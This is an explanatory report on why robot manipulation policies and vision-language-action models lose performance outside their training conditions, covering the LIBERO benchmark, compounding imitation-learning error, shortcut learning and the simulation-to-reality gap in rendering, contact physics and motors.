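# How robot manipulation and perception models lose performance outside their training conditions

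## Robot policies, simulators and the training distribution

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, readings of the robot's joints and usually a written instruction into movements. Developers train policies on recorded demonstrations, in simulators or on both, and a policy tends to work best in scenes that resemble its training data. A different tablecloth, a lamp in another corner, a camera tilted a few degrees or a mug ten centimetres further left can make a previously reliable policy fail often. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in a simulator and its performance on the physical robot.

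Many current manipulation policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers build by taking a neural network pretrained on images and text and training it further to output robot actions. By late 2026, VLAs compete with frontier agents, which are general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that control robots through tools or code.

### From an image to a movement

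*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an openly available vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name, which many later robustness tests use as a baseline. To make an arm with a two-fingered gripper follow an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate", the model uses one image of 224 by 224 pixels from a fixed external camera. A vision network cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which a small second network converts into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model then processes the image and instruction as one sequence and produces seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the fingers.

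Each of the seven numbers in an OpenVLA action can take only 256 values. OpenVLA spaces these evenly between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in its training data, so that a few outliers don't widen the gaps between values. As a side effect, the model cannot output any single movement outside that range.

A controller, which is ordinary software rather than a learned network, takes the policy's seven output numbers and works out how each joint must move to bring the gripper to the requested position. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes a new picture, and the policy makes a new prediction. OpenVLA repeats this cycle about six times a second on one consumer graphics card, so moving a mug for ten seconds takes about sixty predictions. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the starting scene to success, failure or time-out.

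Newer VLAs keep this loop but change its parts. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) changed OpenVLA to predict eight steps at once and to output continuous values instead of 256 levels, which raised the number of actions per second 26-fold. Their best version also receives joint readings and images from a wrist camera, which sits near the gripper and moves with the arm. A frontier agent takes fewer and larger steps. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the language model receives the images and the arm's state, writes out its reasoning and gives a change of pose in centimetres and radians. Inverse kinematics then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in the new pose. On the physical robot, each rollout was limited to 25 such rounds.

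### Demonstrations and the training distribution

Demonstrations often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the images and movements. In *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), experts steered a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional computer mouse. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with both simulated and physical tasks. For the physical tasks, operators moved a leader arm, and a follower arm of the same type copied it. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks, about 18 hours in all.

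In a simulator, software can replace the operator because it has the exact coordinates of the mug and the plate. A motion planner can use these to combine ready-made skills such as "grasp" and "place" into a complete demonstration. Chen and colleagues generated part of their simulated data this way and used virtual-reality teleoperation for tasks that were hard to script.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy π to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of L(π(*o*, *l*), *a*) over every recorded moment, where *o* is the observation, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the action the demonstrator took and L measures the error. This average includes no penalty for a bad action in response to a picture unlike any in the demonstrations, so the policy's behaviour on such pictures depends on how the network happens to generalise.

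The training distribution is the range of scenes, sensor readings and robot states that the training data came from, and how often each occurs. Suppose fifty demonstrations all show a white mug within a hand's breadth of the same spot, under one ceiling light and from one camera position. A red mug is outside this distribution, while a white mug at the edge of the usual area is still inside it, but where there are few demonstrations.

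A VLA's training data usually comes from two stages. OpenVLA's pretraining used 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of physical robot and many scenes, but a laboratory that adopts the model usually fine-tunes it (trains it further) on perhaps a few hundred demonstrations of its own robot and task. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the range learned in pretraining the model keeps after fine-tuning. For policies that learn by reinforcement learning, from a reward for their own successful attempts, the training distribution is the set of scenes in which they practised.

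### What a simulator computes

A simulator replaces the table, the arm and the camera with calculations. In *robosuite*, a widely used framework (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the policy's action goes to a controller, which computes a turning force for each joint. The MuJoCo physics engine then calculates where the arm and the objects will be a moment later, and virtual cameras and joint readings supply the next observation. The arm is a file of shapes, joints and motor limits taken from manufacturers' documentation.

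Contact is the difficult part to simulate. When a robot's fingers close on a mug, the physics engine has to find forces that stop them from passing through each other, and enough friction to keep the mug from slipping. Classical methods place imaginary springs and dampers at the points of contact, which produces equations that are slow to solve (*Lodos*, 2026). MuJoCo uses an approximation that turns each time step into an optimisation problem it can solve efficiently. Other engines, including Bullet and PhysX, were first developed for animation and games, and their designers put plausible-looking motion ahead of accurate contact, according to *ComFree-Sim* (2026). However, NVIDIA's Isaac Lab now runs on a version of PhysX with friction, motor and collision models made for robotics.

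A simulator's renderer produces images by computing the colour of every pixel from the objects' shapes and materials, the lights and the camera's position. Isaac Lab does this by tracing rays of light through reflections and refractions. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) points out that the choice of engine limits the data a simulator can supply, since some engines suit visually varied scenes, others rigid contact and others soft materials. The choice of simulator therefore sets some limits on the training distribution.

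Researchers accept these approximations for practical reasons. In *Isaac Lab*, NVIDIA (2025) notes that collecting data on physical robots is expensive and slow, and that staging collisions and hardware faults is dangerous. A simulated scene can be reset to exactly the same state any number of times, and thousands of copies can run in parallel on graphics processors. Scoring is automatic because the program can check from exact coordinates whether the mug is on the plate. RoboDojo puts each policy through 2,100 rollouts in simulation, while its physical part has ten trials for each of 18 tasks. A person restores the scene before every physical trial, and three evaluators score it afterwards.

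### Three transfers that are easy to confuse

Reports that a policy "failed to transfer" can refer to quite different experiments.

Some robot policies learn in a simulator and then control a physical robot. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues reported training Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, purely by reinforcement learning in simulation. The model then succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a physical two-armed robot, compared with none before this training. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 75%. The model had also never controlled that robot in training, so the result reflects both the move out of simulation and the change of hardware. To isolate the sim-to-real gap, an experimenter has to compare the same policy on matching tasks in simulation and on a physical robot.

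Transfer can also occur without a simulator, when a policy learns from demonstrations in one physical setting, such as a single laboratory bench, and then works with different objects, under different lighting or in another room. Kim and colleagues included a small test of this in their trials on a physical two-armed robot. For a task of putting a named item into a pot, they ran 12 trials under conditions like those in the training data and 12 under conditions outside them. Faulty simulated physics or unrealistic rendering cannot cause a loss of performance in such a test, because the training data did not come from a simulator.

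The remaining kind of transfer is from physical data to a simulator. RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, ranks policies trained on DROID, a collection of demonstrations on physical robots. One of these policies, the VLA π0.5, succeeds in 28.0% of rollouts. The difficulty of the tasks and the unfamiliar look and feel of the simulator may both contribute to the failures, and the score alone cannot separate their effects. Tang and colleagues report 37.3% for their own model on the same benchmark. Their model does better on RoboLab-120, but it had trained in other simulators while π0.5 had trained on camera footage, so the margin is weak evidence about which would do better on physical tabletop tasks.

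Many of the best-known robustness results belong to none of these three. In a perturbation test, the experimenter makes a controlled change to the test scene or the policy's inputs, such as a new table texture, and compares performance with and without it. If training and both tests take place in simulation, the comparison measures robustness, meaning how much performance depends on the thing that changed. It does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because no physical robot is involved. A policy could perform equally well with every simulated texture and still drop real mugs because its training simulator modeled friction incorrectly.

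RoboDojo includes both simulated and physical tasks, but Chen and colleagues state that these are not matched pairs and that the benchmark does not aim to measure direct sim-to-real transfer. The difference between the simulated and physical scores therefore has no clear meaning.

### Measuring the loss

Success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the whole task within the time limit. A rollout in which the gripper releases a mug just short of the plate therefore counts the same as one in which the arm never moves. A progress score gives partial credit by averaging the share of a task's steps or criteria that each rollout satisfies. If the steps are reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and every rollout completes only the first three, the progress score is 75% and the success rate is zero.

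Papers give both success rates and task completion as percentages, so the two are easy to confuse. RoboDojo reports them side by side. Kim and colleagues give success rates for their simulated tests, but their main scores for the physical robot are average percentages of task completion, so readers can learn little about the difference between simulation and reality by comparing the two sets of figures.

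A loss in performance is commonly reported as either an absolute or a relative drop in success rate. If a policy succeeds in 90% of rollouts in the original scene and 60% after a change, the absolute drop is 30 percentage points and the relative drop is one third (30/90). A fall from 40% to 10% is also an absolute drop of 30 points, but the relative drop is three quarters. Relative drops allow a fairer comparison between policies that start from different success rates, although they become erratic when the starting rate is very low. For example, a fall from 4% to 2% is a relative drop of one half but may be due to chance.

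*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on the standard LIBERO benchmark and, without extra training, 80.03% on a perturbed version, a drop of 16.7 points. Failures rose from about 3 to 20 per 100 rollouts.

### The LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is the simulated benchmark on which VLA developers most often report results. Liu and colleagues released it in 2023, originally to study whether a robot can keep learning new tasks without losing old ones. It has 130 tasks built on robosuite, but VLA developers generally use four suites of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate while an identical bowl stands elsewhere in the scene, so only location identifies the right one. LIBERO-Object varies the item to pick up, LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout but varies what the robot must do with them, and LIBERO-Long consists of longer tasks.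 Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations, and the usual evaluation runs 50 rollouts per task, or 2,000 across the four suites.

Training and test scenes in LIBERO are almost alike. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines each part of a LIBERO task's definition and finds that the instruction, the visual surroundings, the set of objects and the condition for success are typically the same in training and testing. Only the objects' starting positions vary, and only slightly. In a scene file that Liu and colleagues print as an example, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 5 centimetres wide and always faces the same way. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a high score may reflect interpolation within a narrow neighbourhood of the training data. The scores are still evidence of skill, since a policy has to grasp, carry and release objects reliably to earn them, but they are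 weak evidence of how it would perform with a bowl 20 centimetres from its training positions.

Success rates on the four suites are also close to 100%. OpenVLA averaged 76.5% in 2024, and the version by Kim and colleagues reached 97.1% in early 2025. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports 98.9% for a new VLA, and *ThinkWAM* (2026) reports 1,974 successes in 2,000 rollouts. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six recent open models, which all scored between 96.5% and 98.1%, so the standard test is not much use for comparing them.

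Frontier agents score lower on LIBERO than the VLAs at the top of the table. Tang and colleagues measured 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum. The top VLAs were trained on the benchmark's tasks, which raises their scores, so the gap does not show that frontier agents are more fragile.

### What experimenters change

Robustness tests expose robots to conditions that the standard benchmark doesn't cover. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes into seven kinds: object layout, including extra clutter; external camera viewpoint; the arm's starting pose; instruction wording; lighting; table and background textures; and image noise or blur. Other studies alter friction, weight or motor response, swap one depth sensor for another, combine several changes, or take the robot to a building it has never worked in.

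Some of these changes, such as a new tablecloth, a dimmer lamp or a shifted camera, alter the image but not the path the gripper should take through the room. Moving the mug or starting the arm from another pose alters the path as well. A policy that merely replays a familiar movement can pass a test with a new tablecloth but will fail once someone moves the mug far enough.

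## How small errors grow into failed tasks

A policy that chooses the right movement in 999 of every 1,000 recorded moments can still fail about a quarter of its tasks. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, which is 50 seconds at OpenVLA's six predictions a second, and a single wrong step ruins it. The chance of finishing the task is then 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. In practice, a robot often recovers from a wrong step, so the effect of an error depends on what the policy does next, in a situation that its training data may not contain.

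### Leaving the demonstrator's states

Behaviour cloning minimises the policy's average error over P, the distribution of states that the demonstrator visited. Once the policy controls the robot, its own movements determine which states come next. Its performance then depends on its average error over Q, the distribution of states that the policy visits, but training never measures that average.

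A gripper reaching for a mug may drift a centimetre to the left of every path in its training demonstrations. No demonstration shows how to get back from there, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong and may carry the gripper further away. Researchers call this compounding error.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a worst-case limit on how errors compound. Let *e* be the probability that the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's on states the demonstrator visits, and let each of *T* steps have a cost between 0 and 1. The policy's expected total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to *T*²*e*, because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and, in the worst case, spoils all the steps that follow. With *e* = 0.001, the limit is 90 for a 300-step task and 360 for a 600-step task. If every step after the first mistake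 adds a cost of 1, the expected added cost in the 300-step task is about 41, which is less than half the limit but also grows roughly with the square of the task's length.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed training a policy on the states it reaches itself. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), starts with a policy cloned from an expert's demonstrations. The policy performs the task while a computer records the states the policy reaches, and the expert labels each state with the action they would have taken. The policy then trains again on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats.

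If a policy has error rate *e* on the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most *uTe*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When *u* is 1, the limit in the 300-step example is 0.3 costly steps instead of 90. If a mistake takes ten steps to repair, *u* is about 10 and the limit is 3. If the mistake can't be repaired, because the mug has rolled off the table, *u* can approach *T* and the advantage over cloning disappears. DAgger comes within a constant of this near-linear limit after a number of training rounds that grows roughly with *uT*. The comparison of 90 with 0.3 favors DAgger a little, since it assumes the same error rate on the expert's states and the policy's own, which may be harder.

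In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues found that extra laps of expert driving did not improve a cloned policy, because the laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the policy no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of getting free. Similarly, if a demonstrator never misses a grasp, the robot's data contains no examples of what to do after a miss.

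### When the growth is slower or faster

DAgger needs an expert to label the states the policy visits, which is often expensive or impractical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argued that plain cloning is better than the quadratic limit suggests. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the policy gives the demonstrator's actions higher probability. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the policy uses one network for every step, the gap between the policy's performance and the demonstrator's grows only linearly with *T*. DAgger then has no general advantage without further assumptions about the policy. In tests on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy did not lose a larger share of the reward on longer tasks.

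Robot movements are usually continuous, however, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that the linear guarantee does not carry over to continuous actions. The guarantee depends on matching the demonstrator's action exactly. A policy can learn to move the gripper very nearly 3 centimetres, but it will almost never output exactly 3, so small deviations remain at nearly every step. Rounding movements to fixed levels, as OpenVLA does, replaces these deviations with rounding errors, which can also compound.

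Simchowitz and colleagues constructed control problems in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. They considered every learning method that produces a smooth policy that reacts only to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For each such method, there is at least one problem on which the error in use grows in proportion to 1.05^*T* times the error achievable on the training data, up to a ceiling, where *T* is the number of steps. That multiplier is about 11 after 50 steps and 130 after 100. The proof pairs two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, and imitating the expert well enough to keep one stable makes the other unstable.

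If the system is unstable, no method that learns from expert demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error. Ordinary cloning avoids this growth if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. These results concern worst cases in specially built systems, not measurements of robot arms. Foster and colleagues tested a walker with continuous actions and did not see such growth. Still, the results show that a low error on demonstrations guarantees little about performance on a long task.

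### How outside changes feed the drift

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur, while the right response to each input stays the same. A robot's own errors can cause it by taking the robot to new states, even when the lamp, camera and tablecloth are as they were in training. People also cause it when they change the scene.

Recent VLAs score nearly perfectly on the standard LIBERO test, where the scenes barely differ from those in training. This suggests that drift caused by the policy's own errors ruins few rollouts in that benchmark, so the larger losses in perturbation tests must start with the perturbation.

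A change in the scene can raise the error rate from the first step. Suppose a new lamp raises the error rate per step, *e*, from 0.001 to 0.005. If one mistake ruins the task, success over 300 steps falls from 74% to 22%, while success over 60 steps falls from 94% to 74%. The same lamp therefore lowers success more in a longer task. The extra mistakes also take the gripper to poses that are not in the demonstrations, and the policy must now handle them under unfamiliar lighting. An engineer who measured the policy's errors by replaying recorded paths under the new lamp would miss this effect.

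### The domain-adaptation bound

Learning theory offers a general limit on how badly a classifier trained in one domain can do in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived it in this form:

target error ≤ source error + ½*d* + λ

The source error is the error in the training domain. Two classifiers from the class under consideration may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The divergence *d* is twice the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs in the class, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two domains that any single classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the class works well in both domains, and training on the source domain alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target.

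A new tablecloth increases *d*. Moving the camera can increase λ as well, because the same image of a mug may now require a different movement. If nothing in the image shows that the camera has moved, no policy can produce the correct movement both before and after the change.

The formula rarely gives a useful number for robots. A large network can usually learn to tell pictures of a white tablecloth from those of a yellow one without error, and for a class of models that flexible, *d* reaches its maximum of 2. The right-hand side is then at least 1. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the formula cannot rule out total failure, even for a policy that ignores the tablecloth.

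Estimating *d* from samples adds another term, which shrinks with the number of images and grows with the flexibility of the class, measured by its VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, tiny for a modern network, and a million images from each domain, this term alone is about 0.7. Measuring λ would require labelled data from the target domain, which developers often lack. Ben-David and colleagues also assumed yes-or-no classification and independent samples, whereas each camera frame in a rollout depends on the policy's earlier movements. Even with an accurate limit on the error per step, we would still not know how those errors compound.

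### Shortcuts in the training data

The divergence *d* counts every difference some model in the class could detect. The features a particular policy uses determine which of these differences do harm. In shortcut learning, a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanied the right action in training. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose demonstrations always have the cup next to a bowl. The policy can infer the cup's position from the bowl and grasp successfully in every training scene, so the fault appears only when someone puts the bowl away from the cup.

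*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a version of this problem in which a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. The paper gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking from the light with very little training error, then fail to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. Covering the dashboard improves the driving, even though it gives the policy less information.

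To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never caught up. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the error on held-out demonstrations and the score in play. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which one policy received a record of the car's past positions. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without the record, but it drove 54% as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

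*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes repeating previous actions as a widespread form of causal confusion. Robot arms move smoothly, so the last movement is often a good guess at the next one. Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot detect a policy that just repeats its previous actions, because those demonstrations contain the same regularity as the training set.

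Policies can also learn shortcuts from differences between the datasets in a large collection. Many VLAs train on Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million demonstrations from separately recorded sub-datasets. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found that only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one sub-dataset. If each sub-dataset also has its own backgrounds and camera positions, a policy can infer the task from the view. When the researchers instructed three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three reached for a Coke can, which belongs to a task from a different sub-dataset.

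Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It equals 4/(*C* + 4) when two equally weighted sub-datasets share no viewpoints or tasks, and viewpoint and task are independent within each. *C* is the total variety, in bits, of viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, *C* is 8 and the result is one third. In both cases, the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset a scene comes from. This clue becomes a smaller part of what there is to learn as *C* grows, but only experiments can show whether a policy stops using it.

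In their main simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues trained two smaller policies from scratch and fine-tuned π0, a pretrained VLA from 2024, on tasks from LIBERO-Spatial with one of the two bowls removed. The training data had 200 demonstrations per task and was split into two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions. In the test, the policies saw each sub-dataset's bowl positions from the other's camera angles. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the test. Wider ranges, or ranges closer together, led to some successes. But when extra viewpoints were added so that each task had its own, the success rate of one of the smaller policies fell to zero.

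The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed by a different camera, and then swapped the cameras. The policy succeeded in 20% of trials. Evaluators also scored each trial from video, giving 1 if the robot clearly attempted the other task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average was 0.6. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, this score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. The new demonstrations also enlarged the training set, but a general shortage of training data would not explain why the robot had so often gone for the wrong object. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 10 physical trials.

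*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as a standing hazard of imitation learning and notes that each known case has needed its own fix or burdensome queries to an expert. It also notes that the cause is disputed, as one earlier work attributed such failures to covariate shift from the policy's own feedback instead of causal confusion. Either could have contributed in the driving experiment. Accumulated drift poorly explains the swapped-camera trials, in which the robot reached for an object that the instruction did not mention.

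### Action chunks, corrections and repeated attempts

Many current policies predict a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, and carry out several of them before using a new image. Kim and colleagues' improved OpenVLA predicts eight steps at once. If a robot executes all eight, a 300-step task takes 38 predictions instead of 300. But more can go wrong in each prediction, so making fewer predictions does not by itself explain why chunking helps.

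Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on stability in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. A policy that reacts to every new state also reacts to the results of its own errors, and a slightly wrong reaction can make those errors larger. During a chunk the policy does not react to new states, which gives a stable system time to settle. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently long chunks keep the error in use within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task is.

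Executing actions in chunks helps only if the robot is stable without the policy's feedback. Arms that receive target positions for the gripper usually are, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards the target. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more steps without executing them had a much weaker effect. In a simulated running task without such a controller, chunking ruined performance. For that task, Zhang and colleagues randomly disturbed the expert's movements during some demonstrations and recorded the action the expert had intended. The data then included recoveries, and the resulting policy did about as well as one trained with DAgger.

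Chunking offers less protection against external disturbances. If the mug slips halfway through a chunk, the arm continues the planned movements until the policy receives another image. More frequent images allow earlier correction, the usual argument for closed-loop control, but only if the policy responds to them correctly. Feedback is most useful in states that resemble the training data and can make errors worse in other states.

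Repeated attempts reduce the effect of a single error, which is the *u* in the limit for DAgger. If each grasp has an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 94% of the time. For this to work, the policy must be able to return to a state where it can try again, and its attempts must not all fail for the same reason. A policy that reaches for the wrong object because of the camera angle will probably do so again.

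Some late-2026 systems avoid part of the problem through their training. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model in states that its own actions had produced, so its training distribution included its own mistakes. The model also had at most 25 rounds on the physical robot, which limited its opportunities to make new mistakes. A camera angle or an object outside its training range could still raise its error rate from the first round.

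## Where simulated scenes and physics differ from real ones

Many things change at once when a policy is moved from a simulator to a physical robot. A real mug may reflect light differently from the simulated one, weigh a little more and slip more easily, and the arm may respond to each command slightly later. Any of these differences can take the robot outside its training distribution, where its errors compound as they do when the scene changes in other ways.

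Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the differences between the two environments from the loss of performance that may follow. They measure the difference in physics as the average of

*D*(*T*_sim(· | *s*, *a*) ‖ *T*_real(· | *s*, *a*))

over the states *s* and actions *a* that occur on the real robot. *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. A similar average compares what simulated and real sensors register in the same state. Neither has to be zero for a policy to transfer. An error of a few millimetres, for example, matters far more when threading a ring onto a rod than when picking up a sponge.

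Errors in a simulator can also inflate a policy's simulated scores. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, so a policy may learn a grasp that works only because the simulated physics is wrong.

### Materials, light and the camera

Renderers that skip ray tracing to run faster often simplify the lighting and use an ideal pinhole camera. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that such a camera leaves out, including lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion of moving objects when a sensor records an image row by row. Many simulators also add random noise of constant strength, whereas real noise varies with light, temperature and motion. A policy trained on these cleaner images may misjudge an object's position in a real room or fail to recognise it. Depth cameras have further errors.

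Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested how much appearance matters by taking policies trained on physical robots and running them in simulation. Their benchmark, SIMPLER, simulates two physical test set-ups. Because the policies had not trained in the simulator, they could not have learned to exploit its errors.

To match the background, Li and colleagues erased the robot and the movable objects from a video frame of the real set-up, then placed the simulated robot and objects in front of the edited frame. They also projected textures from real photographs onto the simulated objects and recoloured the simulated arm. Because the real arm changed colour as it moved through the light, they averaged results over several simulated arm colours.

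An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested three policies on opening and closing drawers. The last column gives the average difference between simulated and real success rates.

| Real background | Matched drawer | Matched robot | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 27.2 |
| no | yes | no | 26.6 |
| no | no | yes | 27.2 |
| no | yes | yes | 32.8 |
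| yes | no | no | 19.8 |
| yes | yes | no | 25.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 13.6 |

Matching everything halved the difference, but matching only the drawer and robot while leaving the background simulated increased it. Li and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between parts of an image can itself worsen a policy's performance. The comparison covers only three policies, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

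The appearance of a single surface can greatly affect how well some policies perform. Octo-Base never picked up a can with the original simulated arm, but succeeded in 29.3% of rollouts with one of the recoloured arms. When Li and colleagues wrapped the physical arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X, so the weakness found in simulation was real. However, the background method needs a fixed camera and does not reproduce objects' shadows accurately.

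### Shape, size and mass

Simulators commonly use two shapes for each object, a detailed one for the renderer and a simpler one for the physics engine. The simplest way to enclose an irregular object is a convex hull, the shape that tightly stretched film would form around it. A mug's hull closes its opening and fills the hole in its handle, so a simulated spoon dropped into the mug would stop at the rim even though the mug looks open.

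X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes how a recent benchmark assigns collision shapes, mass and friction to more than 12,000 rigid objects. The software first tries boxes, spheres and capsules, then a convex hull, and divides the object into several convex parts if a task depends on a hollow. It calculates mass from the object's volume if the mesh is watertight, and otherwise from the volume of a hull or bounding box. Friction is based on a guess at the material from the object's appearance and category. Before the objects are published, a simulated robot has to grasp, carry and release each one that robots are meant to pick up. This test catches objects that behave absurdly, but it doesn't catch smaller errors, such as a mug that is 30% too heavy.

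Li and colleagues also estimated physical properties roughly, looking up the density of common materials with a search engine or GPT-4. To see whether this mattered, they varied the mass of an empty drink can and the friction of the gripper's fingers, and in another task the friction of a cabinet's joints. Success rates changed by no more than 15%, and the simulator still ranked the policies well. However, gripping a light can leaves a wide margin for error in mass and friction, which matter more when an object is close to slipping or when the robot has to push it to an exact spot.

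### Friction and contact

Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction varies with sliding speed. Most physics engines simulate rigid shapes instead. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on force-based grasping, attributes this to the amount of computation that more realistic simulation requires. The typical failure is a grasp that holds in simulation but slips on the real robot.

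Even for rigid objects, physics engines only approximate the laws of contact. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for multi-fingered hands, sorts engines by which of these laws they satisfy. Under these laws, objects do not overlap, and contact forces only push and only act where surfaces touch. Friction does not exceed a fixed multiple of the force pressing the surfaces together, and it opposes sliding as strongly as that limit allows. Satisfying all of these laws together is a much harder mathematical problem, so most engines relax at least one.

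PhysX and Bullet replace the circle of possible friction forces with a polygon, which makes friction stronger in some directions than in others. If the polygon is a square with its corners on the circle, the friction limit is 29% lower midway between corners than at them. MuJoCo keeps the circle but lets objects overlap slightly under load and lets forces act across a small gap when objects slide. In engines of this kind, the depth of the overlap is the pressing force multiplied by a softness setting. With a setting of 0.1 millimetres per newton, a finger pressing on a mug with 5 newtons sinks half a millimetre into it. The developer chooses that setting, and Abuelsamen found no paper that reported the resulting depth for a fingertip holding an object.

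Grasping is especially hard to simulate because it involves several lasting contacts, all close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. Solvers that treat contacts one at a time can produce false jamming forces, which disappear only when the object starts to slide. Some also fail to converge when heavy and light objects touch. Walking robots are easier to simulate because they make and break a few contacts with ground that does not move.

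Current simulators are weak at modeling the sideways force on a fingertip, which gives early warning of a slip. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found Isaac Lab's estimates of this force unreliable for the project's fingertips. The researchers therefore gave the policy only the part of the touch signal perpendicular to the surface, both in simulation and on the physical hand.

Foong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HANDFUL*, compared nine ways of grasping a block with a four-fingered hand. All nine succeeded in 91.5% to 99.3% of simulated rollouts, but in only 10% to 75% of physical trials. Five of the grasps used the palm as well as the fingers, and these generally transferred better. Each grasp had ten physical trials with a black block, which was slightly soft and had higher friction, and ten with a red one. Averaging the results for each kind of grasp gives these success rates:

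| Kind of grasp | Simulation | Black block | Red block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm and fingers (five grasps) | 96% | 54% | 56% |
| Fingertips only (four grasps) | 93% | 43% | 13% |

Changing the block barely affected the palm grasps, but the fingertip grasps lost most of their successes with the red block. Foong and colleagues suggest that a larger, more stable area of contact makes a grasp less sensitive to errors in the simulation, and the difference in results between the blocks fits this explanation. One palm grasp is a clear exception. It had the highest success rate in simulation (99.3%) but one of the two lowest on the robot (10%).

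However, these trials do not isolate the effect of contact. The robot replayed movements recorded in simulation and could not correct them, which Foong and colleagues think also hurt the grasps that need constant adjustment. A policy with live feedback might have lost less performance. Block size may also have differed, since the paper lists about 2.5 to 3 centimetres per side for the simulated blocks and 7 for the physical ones.

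### Motors, delay and calibration

In most simulators, a motor produces the commanded force immediately and in exact proportion. Real motors lag, gears have play, and small commands may produce no movement. Manufacturers also build filters and speed limits into the arm's controller, often without giving users access to them. If an arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and responds 50 milliseconds late, the gripper is a centimetre behind its expected position, so the robot may close its fingers too early or overshoot the object.

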